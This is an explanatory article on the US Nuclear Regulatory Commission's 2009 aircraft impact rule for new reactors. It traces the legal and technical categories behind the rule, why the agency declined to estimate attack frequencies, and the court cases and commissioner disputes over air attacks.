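# The NRC aircraft impact rule: requiring reactors to survive a deliberate attack without estimating its probability

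## How US reactor regulation sorts accidents and attacks

The aircraft impact rule is a regulation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors. It requires the designer of a new power reactor to assume that a large commercial aircraft hits the plant. The designer must show by realistic analysis that, with reduced reliance on the plant's operators, either the reactor core stays cooled or the containment building stays intact, and either the spent fuel stays cooled or its pool stays intact. *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (NRC, 2009) contains the rule and the reasons for it, and assigns no frequency to the crash. The rule is in force as section 50.150 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.150), but under *The Sunset Rule* (NRC, 2026) it lapses on 8 April 2027 unless the agency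 extends it.

The NRC had to fit this requirement into categories it had developed mostly for accidents. Some are technical and some are legal, and their names are easy to confuse.

### How a reactor can release radioactivity

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the radioactive fragments left in the fuel keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat is around 6 or 7 percent of full power at shutdown and roughly half a percent a day later. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that means about 200 megawatts at first and about 15 the next day, enough to boil away the water around the core if nothing removes the heat.

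Once the water is gone, the fuel overheats. Its metal tubes swell and burst, the hot metal reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts. Gases and volatile substances such as radioactive iodine and caesium then escape from the fuel. The containment, a leak-tight structure of steel and concrete around the reactor, is the last barrier between them and the outside air. In 1979 about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the public received very little radiation because the containment held. A plant can therefore protect people nearby by keeping the core cool or, failing that, by keeping the containment intact.

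Operators move spent fuel into a deep pool of water, which cools it and shields people from its radiation. At many plants, the pool is outside the containment. The fuel there is older and gives off much less heat than fuel in the reactor, so if the pool loses its pumps, the crew usually has hours or days to add water, but they would have much less time if the pool had a large hole in it.

### Events inside and outside the design basis

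A design-basis event is one that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) strictest rules of quality and analysis. The press release *NRC Issues Final Rule on New Reactor Aircraft Impact Assessments* (2009) gives large fires, floods, earthquakes, hurricanes and improbable equipment failures such as pipe breaks as examples. The standard case is the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the core escapes. 10 CFR 50.46 requires an applicant to postulate such breaks and calculate whether the emergency core cooling system, which injects replacement water, would keep the fuel from overheating.

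The equipment that keeps a plant safe in a design-basis event counts as "safety-related". It is subject to quality assurance controls, must be shown to work in the heat and steam of an accident, and must comply with industry codes. The NRC also wants two redundant systems for each safety function. These requirements cost money, which is why the choice of category matters so much to a designer.

Beyond-design-basis events fall outside the set of design-basis events, but the NRC may still regulate them, less strictly. In a station blackout, for example, a plant loses all its alternating-current power because the grid and the plant's own emergency generators fail together. The NRC recognized this possibility from operating experience and studies of plant risk after it had settled the original list of design-basis events, and 10 CFR 50.63 now requires a plant to withstand a blackout for a specified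 time and then recover. A companion rule, 10 CFR 50.62, covers cases where the control rods fail to shut the reactor down when they should. The NRC did not require full design-basis treatment for either event, and it later concluded that the less strict treatment had worked.

"Beyond design basis" describes how the regulator treats an event. It does not mean that the event is mild or too unlikely to address. A station blackout, for example, is worse than most events inside the design basis. The treatment can also change while the event stays the same. Under a voluntary alternative to the cooling rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would let licensees move pipe breaks above a certain size out of the design basis and analyse them with realistic assumptions, even though the water would escape just as fast.

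For a distinction that carries this much weight, the boundary has been surprisingly informal. The general definitions in 10 CFR 50.2 use the term "design basis event" to identify safety-related equipment but do not define it or give criteria for choosing the events. By tradition the list has come from a chapter of the Standard Review Plan, the manual that NRC reviewers follow, which the agency wrote with large water-cooled reactors in mind. A proposal that the agency published in July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would sort events by the frequency of the initiating event, meaning the first event in an accident sequence:

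- A design-basis event would be an initiating event at or above a frequency threshold that the NRC accepts.
- A beyond-design-basis event would fall below that threshold but at or above a second one, for credibility. The definition would also take in any other event that a regulation specifically requires applicants to consider.

The agency's slides for a public meeting that August, also titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), describe the treatment for each bin. Design-basis events would keep the traditional conservative methods. For beyond-design-basis events, analysts could assume that conditions are realistic and that all equipment works unless the initiating event has disabled it. They would still have to examine the main uncertainties and any "cliff-edge effects", points at which a slightly worse event leads to a much worse outcome. Events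 below the credibility threshold would get no regulatory treatment unless a regulation names them. The slides give December 2026 as the publication date for the final rule.

That exception is the part of the proposal relevant to deliberate attacks. An event without a known frequency cannot be placed above or below a frequency threshold, so such a scheme can include it only while some regulation covers it.

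### Deterministic and probabilistic analysis

Analyses of an event also differ in whether they use its frequency. A deterministic analysis assumes that a specified event happens and works out the consequences. For a loss-of-coolant accident, the analyst assumes that a pipe breaks and that one of the redundant safety systems also fails, then calculates how hot the fuel gets and checks whether the result is within a limit. The frequency of pipe breaks may have influenced which events were chosen for analysis, but the calculation does not use it. Most US licences rest on such analyses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes licences under Parts 50 and 52 of its regulations, the two older licensing routes, as having a largely deterministic basis.

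A probabilistic risk assessment starts from how often things go wrong. It combines the frequencies of initiating events with the chances of later failures and with their consequences. Take a single sequence, with numbers invented for the purpose. A plant loses its connection to the grid once in 50 years. The chance that all its emergency generators then fail is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the crew cannot restore power before the core overheats is 1 in 10. The frequency of core damage by this route is

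$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{500{,}000} \text{ per year.}$$

A full assessment does this for a great many sequences. If sequence $i$ has an initiating frequency $f_i$, a combined probability $p_i$ that the later failures all follow, and a consequence $c_i$ (in radiation dose, say), the total risk is

$$R = \sum_i f_i \, p_i \, c_i.$$

Probabilistic analysis can show that a combination of small failures is more dangerous than a large pipe break, and it can show designers where additional spending would reduce risk most. Deterministic analysis does both badly. But every term in the probabilistic sum begins with $f_i$, the frequency of an initiating event, which someone has to estimate. For grid failures, analysts can use decades of records.

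In practice, US regulation mixes the two methods. Part 53, the newest licensing route, requires a comprehensive risk assessment of the whole design. Yet its text, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, still defines design-basis accidents as postulated sequences of events that set design criteria "through deterministic analyses". Part 53 also keeps the older principle of defence in depth, which requires several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on only one. The stated purpose of these layers is to compensate for uncertainty, and this reason for caution applies even without a good value for $f_i$.

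The division between accidents and attacks can be awkward when applied to aircraft. Under the siting rules in 10 CFR Part 100, applicants for new reactors must assess the hazard of an accidental crash at their site to decide whether it belongs in the design basis. Analysts can use flight paths, traffic counts and accident records to estimate that hazard, but not to estimate how often a hijacker would fly the same type of aircraft into the same wall.

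### Adequate protection and safety enhancement

Reactor safety requirements also fall into two legal categories. Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets the standard for licensing as "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define "adequate" numerically and leaves the judgment to the NRC. The agency must require whatever it finds necessary for adequate protection, regardless of cost. It may also require safety enhancements beyond that level, but it must justify them against their cost.

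The NRC's legal distinction between adequate protection and enhancements does not match its technical distinction between design-basis and beyond-design-basis events. The design basis determines how strictly an applicant must analyse an event and build for it, and adequate protection determines whether the NRC may take cost into account. Since a 2002 order, the NRC has required plants to plan for losing large areas to fire or explosion. This requirement, now in 10 CFR 50.155(b)(2) and called here the mitigation rule, concerns beyond-design-basis events, but the NRC considers it necessary for adequate protection. The NRC classed the aircraft impact rule, which also concerns a beyond-design-basis event, as an enhancement.

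### The design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts attacks on reactors in a separate category called the design basis threat, which is easily confused with the design-basis event. The threat is defined in 10 CFR 73.1 and describes the attackers that a plant's security force must be able to defeat. It includes armed groups, insiders who help them, and vehicle bombs. Licensees must defend against it "with high assurance". The design basis threat mainly tests a plant's guards, fences and gates, while a design-basis event mainly tests its pumps, pipes and walls.

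The NRC excludes attacks by aircraft from the design basis threat for two reasons. First, a private security force cannot reasonably be expected to stop an airliner with the weapons it may legally own. Second, such an attack resembles an act of war, and 10 CFR 50.13 relieves reactor licensees of any duty to design or defend their plants against attacks by enemies of the United States. The first reason is hard to dispute. The second, if read broadly, would also count against requiring plants to be designed to withstand a crash, because 50.13 covers design as well as defence.

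The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says the federal government is responsible for stopping the aircraft. It named the Federal Aviation Administration, the intelligence agencies and NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that monitors North American airspace, and said it expected their efforts to "effectively preclude" an attack. This expresses confidence in other agencies but gives reactor designers no figure to use in a risk assessment.

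### The 1985 policy on severe accidents

The NRC had faced a related difficulty in the mid-1980s, a few years after Three Mile Island, when it considered whether to write new rules for severe accidents, those worse than the accidents in the design basis. In its "Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants", published in August 1985, the Commission concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk to the public and needed no action on account of severe accidents. It expected vendors of new plants to achieve "a higher standard of severe accident safety performance than their prior designs". In a 1994 policy statement on advanced reactors, the NRC again expected improvement, in the form of "enhanced margins of safety" and simpler or passive ways to achieve them. It restated this expectation in 2008.

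The 2009 rule cites the 1985 statement as its model. Both treat old and new plants differently, and the practical case for this is strong because thickening a wall or moving a pump on a drawing costs a small fraction of what it does in a finished building. The distinction is also legally convenient, since it let the NRC ask for more from future designs without conceding that the plants already running were unsafe. The NRC believes the approach has worked because it considers every design it has certified since to be a substantial improvement in safety. The agency is judging its own policy, but the newer designs do rely less on pumps and operators than the older ones.

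The 1985 statement is only a partial precedent for regulating attacks. It expressed an expectation, whereas the aircraft impact rule sets binding criteria for applicants. The severe accidents that the Commission had in mind in 1985 also began with failures of pipes, valves and power supplies. Unlike attacks, these failures are not deliberate, and engineers can at least debate how often they happen.

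On 11 September 2001 hijackers flew three airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and a fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. A similar crash into a reactor could start fires, break pipes and cut off power all at once, like an accident that the plant's safety systems should handle, but it would also be a deliberate act and so seem a matter for security. Treating it as a design-basis event would bring in all the requirements for redundancy and conservative analysis. Including it in the design basis threat would make guards responsible for stopping an attack they could not stop. There is also no record from which to estimate the rate of such attacks, so it is unclear which category fits.

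## Deciding whether to estimate how often the attack will happen

An accidental crash and a deliberate one can be physically identical, but the NRC estimates a frequency only for the accidental kind.

### The calculation for accidental crashes

For accidents, reviewers follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Aircraft Hazards* (2010), section 3.5.1.6 of the Standard Review Plan. An applicant passes if aircraft accidents would cause radiation doses above the NRC's siting guidelines less often than about once in ten million years ($10^{-7}$ per year). An applicant that fails must design for a particular aircraft of stated weight and speed, and show that the plant can still shut down safely after the impact and the fire.

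Many sites pass on distance alone. The NRC treats the probability as low enough "by inspection" if all of these conditions hold:

- The plant is 5 to 10 miles from an airport that has fewer than $500D^2$ take-offs and landings a year, where $D$ is the distance in miles. At 8 miles the limit is 32,000. Beyond 10 miles the limit rises to $1{,}000D^2$.
- The plant is at least 5 miles from military training routes. Routes with more than 1,000 flights a year, or with activities such as practice bombing, need a closer look.
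- The plant is at least 2 miles beyond the edge of any federal airway, holding pattern or approach pattern.

A plant underneath an airway fails the last condition, so the analyst has to calculate. One formula for the yearly probability of a crash into the plant is

$$P_{FA} = \frac{C \times N \times A}{w}.$$

Here $C$ is the chance of a crash per mile flown, $N$ is the number of flights a year along the airway, $A$ is the plant's effective area in square miles, and $w$ is the width of the airway in miles. For a plant outside the airway, $w$ also includes twice the distance from the plant to the airway's edge. For commercial aircraft the NRC has used $C = 4 \times 10^{-10}$, or one crash in 2.5 billion miles. Multiplying $C$ by $N$ gives the crashes per year for each mile of airway. Dividing by $w$ spreads them evenly across the airway's width, and multiplying by $A$ gives the number per year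 that would hit the plant.

Suppose that 30,000 airliners a year, about 82 a day, fly along an airway 10 miles wide with a plant beneath it, and that the plant's effective area is 0.02 square miles, or about 13 acres. Then

$$P_{FA} = \frac{4 \times 10^{-10} \times 30{,}000 \times 0.02}{10} = 2.4 \times 10^{-8} \text{ per year,}$$

which is about once in 42 million years. That is a quarter of the screening value, so the plant passes even if every crash would cause a large release.

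Estimating the effective area takes some judgement, though. It includes the "shadow" that the buildings cast on the ground at the angle of the assumed crash, plus the area in which an aircraft could land short and skid into them. An analyst who assumed a shallower descent and a longer skid might get 0.1 square miles. That would make the result $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, slightly above the screening value, and the applicant would have to argue that only some of those crashes would release much radioactivity.

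Some of the data are also sparse. For plants near airports, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a table of fatal crashes per square mile for each take-off or landing, and the airline figures come from a 1973 paper. The figure is 16.7 in 100 million within a mile of the runway's end. It falls to 0.27 at four to five miles, is zero between five and eight miles, and rises to 0.14 between eight and nine. Airliners can crash six miles from a runway, so the zeros presumably mean that the sample contained no such crash.

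No airliner has hit a US reactor by accident, so analysts can't count such crashes directly. They instead break the event into factors, and the main ones (crashes per mile and flights per year) have long records. These factors also don't depend on how strong the plant is. An aircraft with failed engines is no more likely to come down on a thin roof than on a thick one, so a designer can double the roof's thickness without changing $P_{FA}$.

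### The Private Fuel Storage decision

After 11 September 2001 the NRC had to decide whether it could estimate how often deliberate attacks would happen. The company Private Fuel Storage wanted to keep spent reactor fuel in casks on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation in the Utah desert. The State of Utah asked the NRC to consider a suicide attack on the site with a fully loaded jumbo jet. Utah relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects of major decisions before making them.

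Utah was already in a dispute about aircraft at the same site. F-16 fighters from Hill Air Force Base fly down Skull Valley towards a test range, and the state used the NRC's standard calculation to argue that the probability of an accidental crash into the casks was too high to ignore. Utah offered no such calculation for the hijacked jet and instead asked the NRC to assume the attack would happen and assess the consequences.

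In December 2002, the Commission, the panel that heads the agency, refused to estimate how often an attack would happen. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Private Fuel Storage L.L.C* (2002), it described risk as probability multiplied by consequences and wrote that it had "no way to calculate the probability portion of the equation", except in terms too general to mean much. The Commission reasoned that geological and weather records make a region's earthquakes and storms reasonably predictable, but it knew of no comparable principles for predicting an attack on a particular facility. In a 1989 case about the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, a federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument because the challengers had not shown any way to analyse the risk of sabotage.

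A rough calculation supports the Commission on this point. If an event has a constant rate and has not happened in $n$ years of observation, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about $3/n$ per year. The United States had 104 licensed power reactors in 2002. A century without an attack on any of them would provide 10,400 reactor-years of observation, giving an upper bound of about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ per reactor per year. That bound is nearly 3,000 times the value that the NRC uses to screen out accidental crashes, so even a century without an attack could not show that attacks are rare enough to ignore.

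The Commission wrote that even a qualitative assessment would be "highly speculative", but two paragraphs later it guessed that the probability of a catastrophic attack on the site was "actually minuscule". Its reasons were all qualitative: stronger cockpit doors, better screening and intelligence, robust casks, and the existence of "many targets far more inviting" than a remote desert site. These may well be good reasons, and they show that the Commission did have a view of the likelihood, though it lacked a figure that it could defend in a hearing.

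The Commission also rejected Utah's proposal to assume the attack would happen without estimating its probability. It said this would turn the review into a worst-case analysis, which NEPA does not require under a 1989 Supreme Court ruling. Such an analysis has no natural end, because one can always add a detail that makes the imagined disaster worse. The Commission argued that Utah's reasoning would require reviews of individual highways, dams and bridges to cover terrorism too. It also worried that public hearings about where a plant is weakest would help attackers.

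Less than seven years later the NRC required reactor designers to do nearly what Utah had asked for. The two positions can be reconciled. An environmental review is meant to tell an agency and the public what a project will probably do, so an effect of unknown probability can distort it, whereas a design requirement only has to establish what the building can withstand. The NRC also avoided an endless search for worse scenarios by specifying one crash that every applicant had to analyse.

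### The courts' answers

Two federal appeals courts gave opposite answers on whether NEPA requires the NRC to consider terrorism. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC*, local groups challenged the agency's refusal to consider an attack when it reviewed a proposed store for spent fuel at Diablo Canyon in California. Judge Thomas of the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, wrote that the agency considered an attack too "remote and speculative" for its consequences to need any consideration. The court ruled against the NRC in June 2006. *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a note by the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, reports the holding that the NRC had erred as a matter of law in deciding that NEPA does not require it to consider the effects of terrorist attacks.

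The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, asked the Supreme Court to take the case. One question in the Justice Department's *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace* is whether the NRC must consider an attack even when the risk "is not sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2007, so in the Ninth Circuit the NRC could no longer use the lack of a risk estimate as a reason not to consider an attack.

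The duty turned out to be fairly light. The NRC wrote a supplemental assessment, and the group went back to court to challenge its adequacy and demand a closed hearing on the sensitive material. The Ninth Circuit denied the petition in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). The court was still applying its 2006 ruling in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), where it held that the Navy had to address a possible attack on a site in downtown San Diego and had done so adequately.

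New Jersey made a similar argument and lost. It wanted the NRC to study a terrorist airstrike on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing the plant's licence for 20 years. In March 2009 the Third Circuit (2009) held that renewing the licence did not have a "reasonably close causal relationship" with the environmental effects of an attack. It added that the NRC had already addressed those effects in its general and site-specific environmental statements. The ruling put the two circuits in conflict, as Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) pointed out within two weeks, so what the NRC had to study now depended on where a plant was located.

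Neither court required the NRC to estimate how often attacks would happen. The Ninth Circuit held that the NRC could not leave attacks out of its environmental review just because it could not quantify their likelihood. The Third Circuit held that the NRC could leave them out, however likely they were, because its licensing decision was not a close enough cause of the damage. The Third Circuit's argument is harder to apply to a new design than to an old plant's licence, because although the regulator does not cause the attack in either case, the damage depends partly on the design it approves.

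### How defences change the attack rate

Better intelligence might fill some of the gap the Commission described in 2002. An attack rate would still differ from an accident rate, because attackers choose their targets and a strong defence can change their choice.

Take two sites, A and B. An attack on site A succeeds with probability 0.5 and an attack on site B with probability 0.1. The attacker knows this, makes $\lambda$ attempts a year, and always goes for the easier site. The yearly rate of successful attacks is then

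$$R = \lambda \times \max(p_A,\, p_B),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two chances of success. Now suppose that the owner of site A strengthens it until only 5 percent of attacks there would succeed.

| | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | Site attacked | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.1 | A | $0.5\lambda$ |
| A strengthened | 0.05 | 0.1 | B | $0.1\lambda$ |
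| Both strengthened | 0.05 | 0.05 | Either | $0.05\lambda$ |

With only site A strengthened, successful attacks fall by 80 percent. An analyst who treated the attack rate on site A as fixed would calculate a 90 percent fall, from $0.5\lambda$ to $0.05\lambda$. The analyst would understate the remaining risk by half and place it at the wrong site. The risk at site B has risen from zero to $0.1\lambda$, although nothing physical has changed there.

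Lowering site A's figure from 0.1 to 0.05 also made no difference to the total until someone strengthened site B, because at 0.1 the two sites were equally easy to attack. Once both were at 0.05, the total fell by the full 90 percent. This is an argument for holding all sites to the same standard. The aircraft impact rule does so only in part, since it covers new reactors but not those already running.

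The size of the error depends on the attacker. Someone who cannot tell the sites apart and chooses at random would succeed $0.3\lambda$ times a year before the work at site A and $0.075\lambda$ times after it, a fall of 75 percent. Someone who attacks a stadium instead leaves both reactors with no risk, and the nuclear regulator's figures would look excellent even though the public was no safer. The Commission's remark about "more inviting" targets than the Utah casks depends on this kind of substitution. An attacker might also keep the same target and change the method, for example from an airliner to a truck bomb.

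The argument is weaker for attackers who are fixed on one target because of what it symbolises or because they have spent years planning to attack it. A constant rate might be a fair approximation for them, but an analyst would first have to know which sort of attacker to expect, a step that isn't needed when estimating how often engines fail.

### The case for estimating anyway

A regulator still has to make some judgement of likelihood. Money spent on protecting a plant against airliners cannot be spent on guards, flood barriers or backup generators, so the regulator has to rank the hazards. Ranking them by consequences alone would put extremely unlikely events, such as a large meteorite hitting the reactor, near the top.

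Choosing which attack to write a rule about already involves judging how likely it is. The NRC wrote a requirement for large commercial aircraft but not for heavy artillery, which could also wreck a plant but is clearly less likely to be used, even without a formal estimate. The agency listed the aircraft used on September 11 and its discussions of terrorist threats with other agencies among the factors behind the crash it specified. In 2026 it called an aircraft attack "significantly less likely" than it had been in 2009, which is hard to say without some idea of how likely it was before. If the agency published even a wide range for that likelihood, other people could criticise it.

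Defenders of estimates can also point to the airport table, which has zeros between five and eight miles. Analysts accept rough figures for accidents, so it seems unreasonable to demand perfect ones for attacks. Utah made a modest version of this argument in 2002, saying that qualitative evidence could make an attack foreseeable, such as a specific threat from a group that apparently had the means to carry it out.

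These are good arguments for using estimates to rank hazards, but much weaker ones for using them to screen hazards out. An estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten and still show correctly that airliners deserve attention before artillery. But showing that an attack on a given plant is rarer than once in ten million years requires an estimate that is reliable in a range where there is no evidence. A frequency threshold would also give applicants a reason to argue about terrorists' intentions. Since risk is calculated by multiplying the attack rate by other factors, an applicant could meet any risk limit by assuming a low enough rate, without changing the building.

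### Assuming the attack and calculating the damage

There is a middle course between estimating everything and estimating nothing. The risk from an attack is

$$R = \lambda \times P(\text{damage} \mid \text{attack}) \times c,$$

where $\lambda$ is now the yearly rate of attacks on the plant, $c$ is the size of the consequences, and the middle term is the chance of damage given that an attack happens. A regulator can leave $\lambda$ blank, assume the attack, and have the designer work on the middle term. Analysts call the result a conditional probability, and the risk that goes with it is conditional risk.

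Suppose an airliner hits the plant and, to use invented numbers, breaks through the outer wall with probability 0.2. If it does, fire and debris disable all the cooling systems with probability 0.25, and the containment then fails with probability 0.4. The probability of a large release given an impact is $0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.02$. If the designer moves one set of pumps to the far side of the plant, the chance of losing all cooling drops from 0.25 to 0.05, and the probability of a large release given an impact drops to 0.004. This is a fivefold reduction whether attacks happen once a century or once in a million years.

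This comparison remains valid even if attackers switch targets, because a stronger plant is unlikely to attract more attacks than a weaker one. In the two-site example, 0.5 and 0.05 were the correct conditional probabilities for site A before and after the work. The mistake was multiplying both by the same attack rate.

The conditional figure cannot show whether moving the pumps was worth the money or whether an airliner was the right attack to assume. A plant that scores 0.004 against an aircraft might do very badly against something else. Settling either question requires at least a rough estimate of $\lambda$.

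The aircraft impact rule takes this middle course. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stated that the specified crash "will not be linked to threat assessments", so the requirement does not automatically tighten after news of a plot or relax after quiet years. This gives designers a stable requirement, which the NRC cited when explaining why they need not repeat the assessment to renew a certified design that already complies.

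The NRC left only the attack's frequency out of the analysis, so applicants can still use probability in the steps that follow. In the preamble, the explanation published with the rule, the NRC accepts quantitative methods that are "either deterministic or probabilistic" as well as qualitative ones such as expert panels. For example, an applicant could assume the crash and then estimate the chance that burning fuel gets past a damaged door, or that a pump keeps running after the shock. The method has to be reasonable and technically acceptable, and the applicant can show this by pointing out that practitioners generally accept it.

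The NRC did not set a minimum probability of success for passing. If an applicant's analysis found a 97 percent chance of keeping the core cool, the applicant could not tell from the rule whether that was enough.

Leaving out frequency makes the most difference at a remote site. An applicant in the desert, far from any airport, airway or training route, can pass the accidental-crash assessment on location alone, but the aircraft impact rule still requires it to assume that an airliner hits the plant. An applicant that does its own site-specific assessment may take credit for mountains or neighbouring structures, but only because they block some directions of approach. If the aircraft impact rule lapses in April 2027, the accidental-crash assessment will stay in force, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has named section 3.5.1.6 as the guidance for reviewing it. The desert plant would still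 need plans for large fires and explosions under the mitigation rule, but its designer would no longer have to show that it can withstand an airliner impact.

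## Choosing the legal standing of the requirement

After September 2001 the NRC could respond to the threat of an airliner attack in four ways. It could add aircraft to the design basis threat, make an airliner crash a design-basis event, order plants to prepare emergency measures for the damage, or write a separate rule for the designers of new reactors. The agency ordered emergency measures within six months and issued a design rule in 2009, but it never added aircraft to the design basis threat or made a crash a design-basis event.

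### The February 2002 order

Nobody had designed the operating plants to withstand a large jet. Studies after the attacks found that many, but not all, safety systems were inside hardened structures. As Judge Hall recounted in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the worst case was a crash that led to "serious damage if not total meltdown" of the core. Such damage would require several failures together, many of which would depend on the plant's layout.

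On 25 February 2002 the NRC ordered every operating plant to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion. Owners had to find ways to keep or restore cooling of the core, containment and spent fuel pool using equipment they already had or could readily get. For example, a crew might run hoses from a portable pump to the pool. The order did not specify an aircraft, because the crew's task is much the same whatever started the fire.

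Putting the order into practice took years. NRC inspectors visited in 2002 and 2003 and found large differences between the plants' strategies. The agency then wrote a list of best practices, asked plants to consider them by the end of August 2005 and inspected again. In June 2006 it issued further orders, and Commissioner Gregory Jaczko was still writing to his colleagues about how to settle the matter, in *Potential Closure of the Issues Surrounding the February 22, 2002, Security Orders* (Jaczko, 2006). The agency first proposed to put the requirement in its security regulations, then moved it to the conditions of reactor licences. It published the final text, known as the mitigation rule, in March 2009.

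Emergency measures had an advantage for existing plants because they required no structural changes. But they depend on people acting correctly in a damaged and possibly burning plant, and the NRC later gave this as a reason to require more of new designs.

### Aircraft and the design basis threat

The NRC had changed the design basis threat in response to events before. The first version, in 1977, covered saboteurs with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. In 1994, after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and an intrusion at a nuclear plant, the agency added a vehicle bomb and required plants to install barriers to keep vehicles out.

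In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a California advocacy group, asked the NRC to expand the threat that plants must defend against to include an attacking force as large as that of September 11, arriving by land, water or air. It also asked the NRC to require "beamhenges", rings of steel beams strung with cables and netting, to break up an aircraft before it reached the buildings. Attorneys general from seven states supported the petition. The following year Congress told the NRC to revise the threat and to consider twelve factors, including attack by air. About 820 public comments favoured beamhenges or similar barriers.

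The revised threat included attacks by several teams at once, boat bombs and cyberattacks, but no aircraft. Four of the five commissioners approved it in January 2007, and Jaczko approved it in part. *Commission Voting Record* (Vietti-Cook, 2007) contains the votes and the staff's draft. The staff wrote that they chose tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for. A hijacked airliner meets that test, so the NRC needed another reason to exclude it.

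The NRC's main reason was that a private guard force cannot stop an airliner. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan counted about 8,000 security officers at 64 sites, or roughly 25 on duty at each site at any time, and they were mostly limited to weapons available to civilians. If they had anti-aircraft weapons, someone would have to identify the aircraft as hostile and get permission to fire within minutes, and the wreckage could land on people nearby. The NRC also rejected a federal guard force, which it estimated would need more than 7,000 new government employees and might cost over $1 billion a year. It expected confusion over who was in command, because one group of workers would run the plant and another would defend it.

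This argument is convincing about shooting down aircraft, but a steel barrier such as a beamhenge does not need a guard to operate it. McGaffigan answered that the design basis threat describes attackers whom guards must defeat, so a requirement for barriers belonged in a different regulation. He also wrote that beamhenges would provide "almost no additional protection at exorbitant cost". He argued that the military would warn a plant of a diverted aircraft in real time, the operators would put the reactor in its safest state before the impact, and the crew would then use the emergency measures. He thought the NRC's research showed that the vast majority of such crashes would be no worse than "a very expensive industrial accident", with no release of radioactivity.

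The other ground was 10 CFR 50.13, the exemption for attacks by enemies of the United States. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted it in 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. A federal appeals court upheld it the next year in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The court accepted that designing reactors to withstand the full range of modern weapons was impracticable, and that the country as a whole shares the risk of enemy attack. It held that Congress had not required the agency to consider such attacks, but it did not bar the agency from considering them.

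The NRC has not relied on 50.13 consistently. In 1994 the industry argued that 50.13 ruled out the vehicle-bomb requirement, and the agency replied that putting up a vehicle barrier is far more practicable than defending against missiles. In March 2007 the agency again refused to let the industry use 50.13 against the revised threat, writing that the attackers' capabilities mattered, not their nationality or sponsor. It left aircraft out of that threat because private guards could not be expected to stop them. Yet by October, the NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactor Designs* (2007) cited 50.13 as a second "well-established" basis for excluding aircraft.

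Jaczko wanted a separate rulemaking to define the boundary, which he would have drawn at the point where the government had to encourage private paramilitary forces. The 1994 interpretation is probably more useful to designers. If 50.13 excludes only protection that is impracticable for a private company, it does not prevent the NRC from requiring a stronger wall, which is much closer to a vehicle barrier than to a missile battery.

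### *Public Citizen v. NRC*

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace challenged the exclusion in the Ninth Circuit. New York State brought its own petition, and California filed in support. They argued that the NRC had acted arbitrarily and unlawfully in leaving out air attacks and should have considered them in its environmental review of the rule.

The Public Citizen brief objected to basing the official threat on what private guards can reasonably handle. This is the weak point in the NRC's position, because the official threat then stops growing at the limit of the guards' abilities, even if the real threat exceeds it. The challengers also had a precedent in a 1987 appeals court decision, which barred the NRC from considering cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. Under that decision, the standard was unlawful if "reasonable" meant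 affordable. The NRC answered that the limit came from the law on weapons, its own experience and its assessments of the threat, and not from cost. Jaczko, who disagreed with his colleagues about much else, also denied that the limit on guards was financial.

The court denied the petition in July 2009, six weeks after the NRC published the aircraft impact rule. According to Courthouse News, the judges wrote that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection" and that plants need not protect against "each and every" attack. ELR's case summary, *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), notes that Congress had told the NRC only to "consider" attacks from the air. Judge Thomas, who had written the 2006 ruling against the agency, dissented in part.

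Courts reviewing this kind of decision ask only whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation. They may not substitute their own judgment. The challengers' defeat therefore left the choice with the NRC, but it did not establish that the operating plants could survive a crash.

### The commissioners disagree about new plants

Excluding the threat left open what the NRC should ask of reactors not yet built, and the commissioners were already divided on it. In December 2006, Chairman Dale Klein told a congressman that the agency was applying the lessons of its security work to new designs. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko disagreed with the substance of Klein's letter and sent his own. In *Responses from Chairman Dale Klein and Commissioner Gregory Jaczko* (2006), he wrote that the NRC should require new plants to "successfully withstand" commercial aircraft crashes,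 rather than merely share insights with reactor vendors and ask for assessments.

In September 2006 the staff had proposed a different draft rule, 10 CFR 73.62, which would have put a broad security assessment in the security regulations. Designers would have had to plan for large fires and explosions, identify "target sets" (groups of equipment that an attacker would have to disable together to cause serious damage), and describe design features that protected those sets against the design basis threat.

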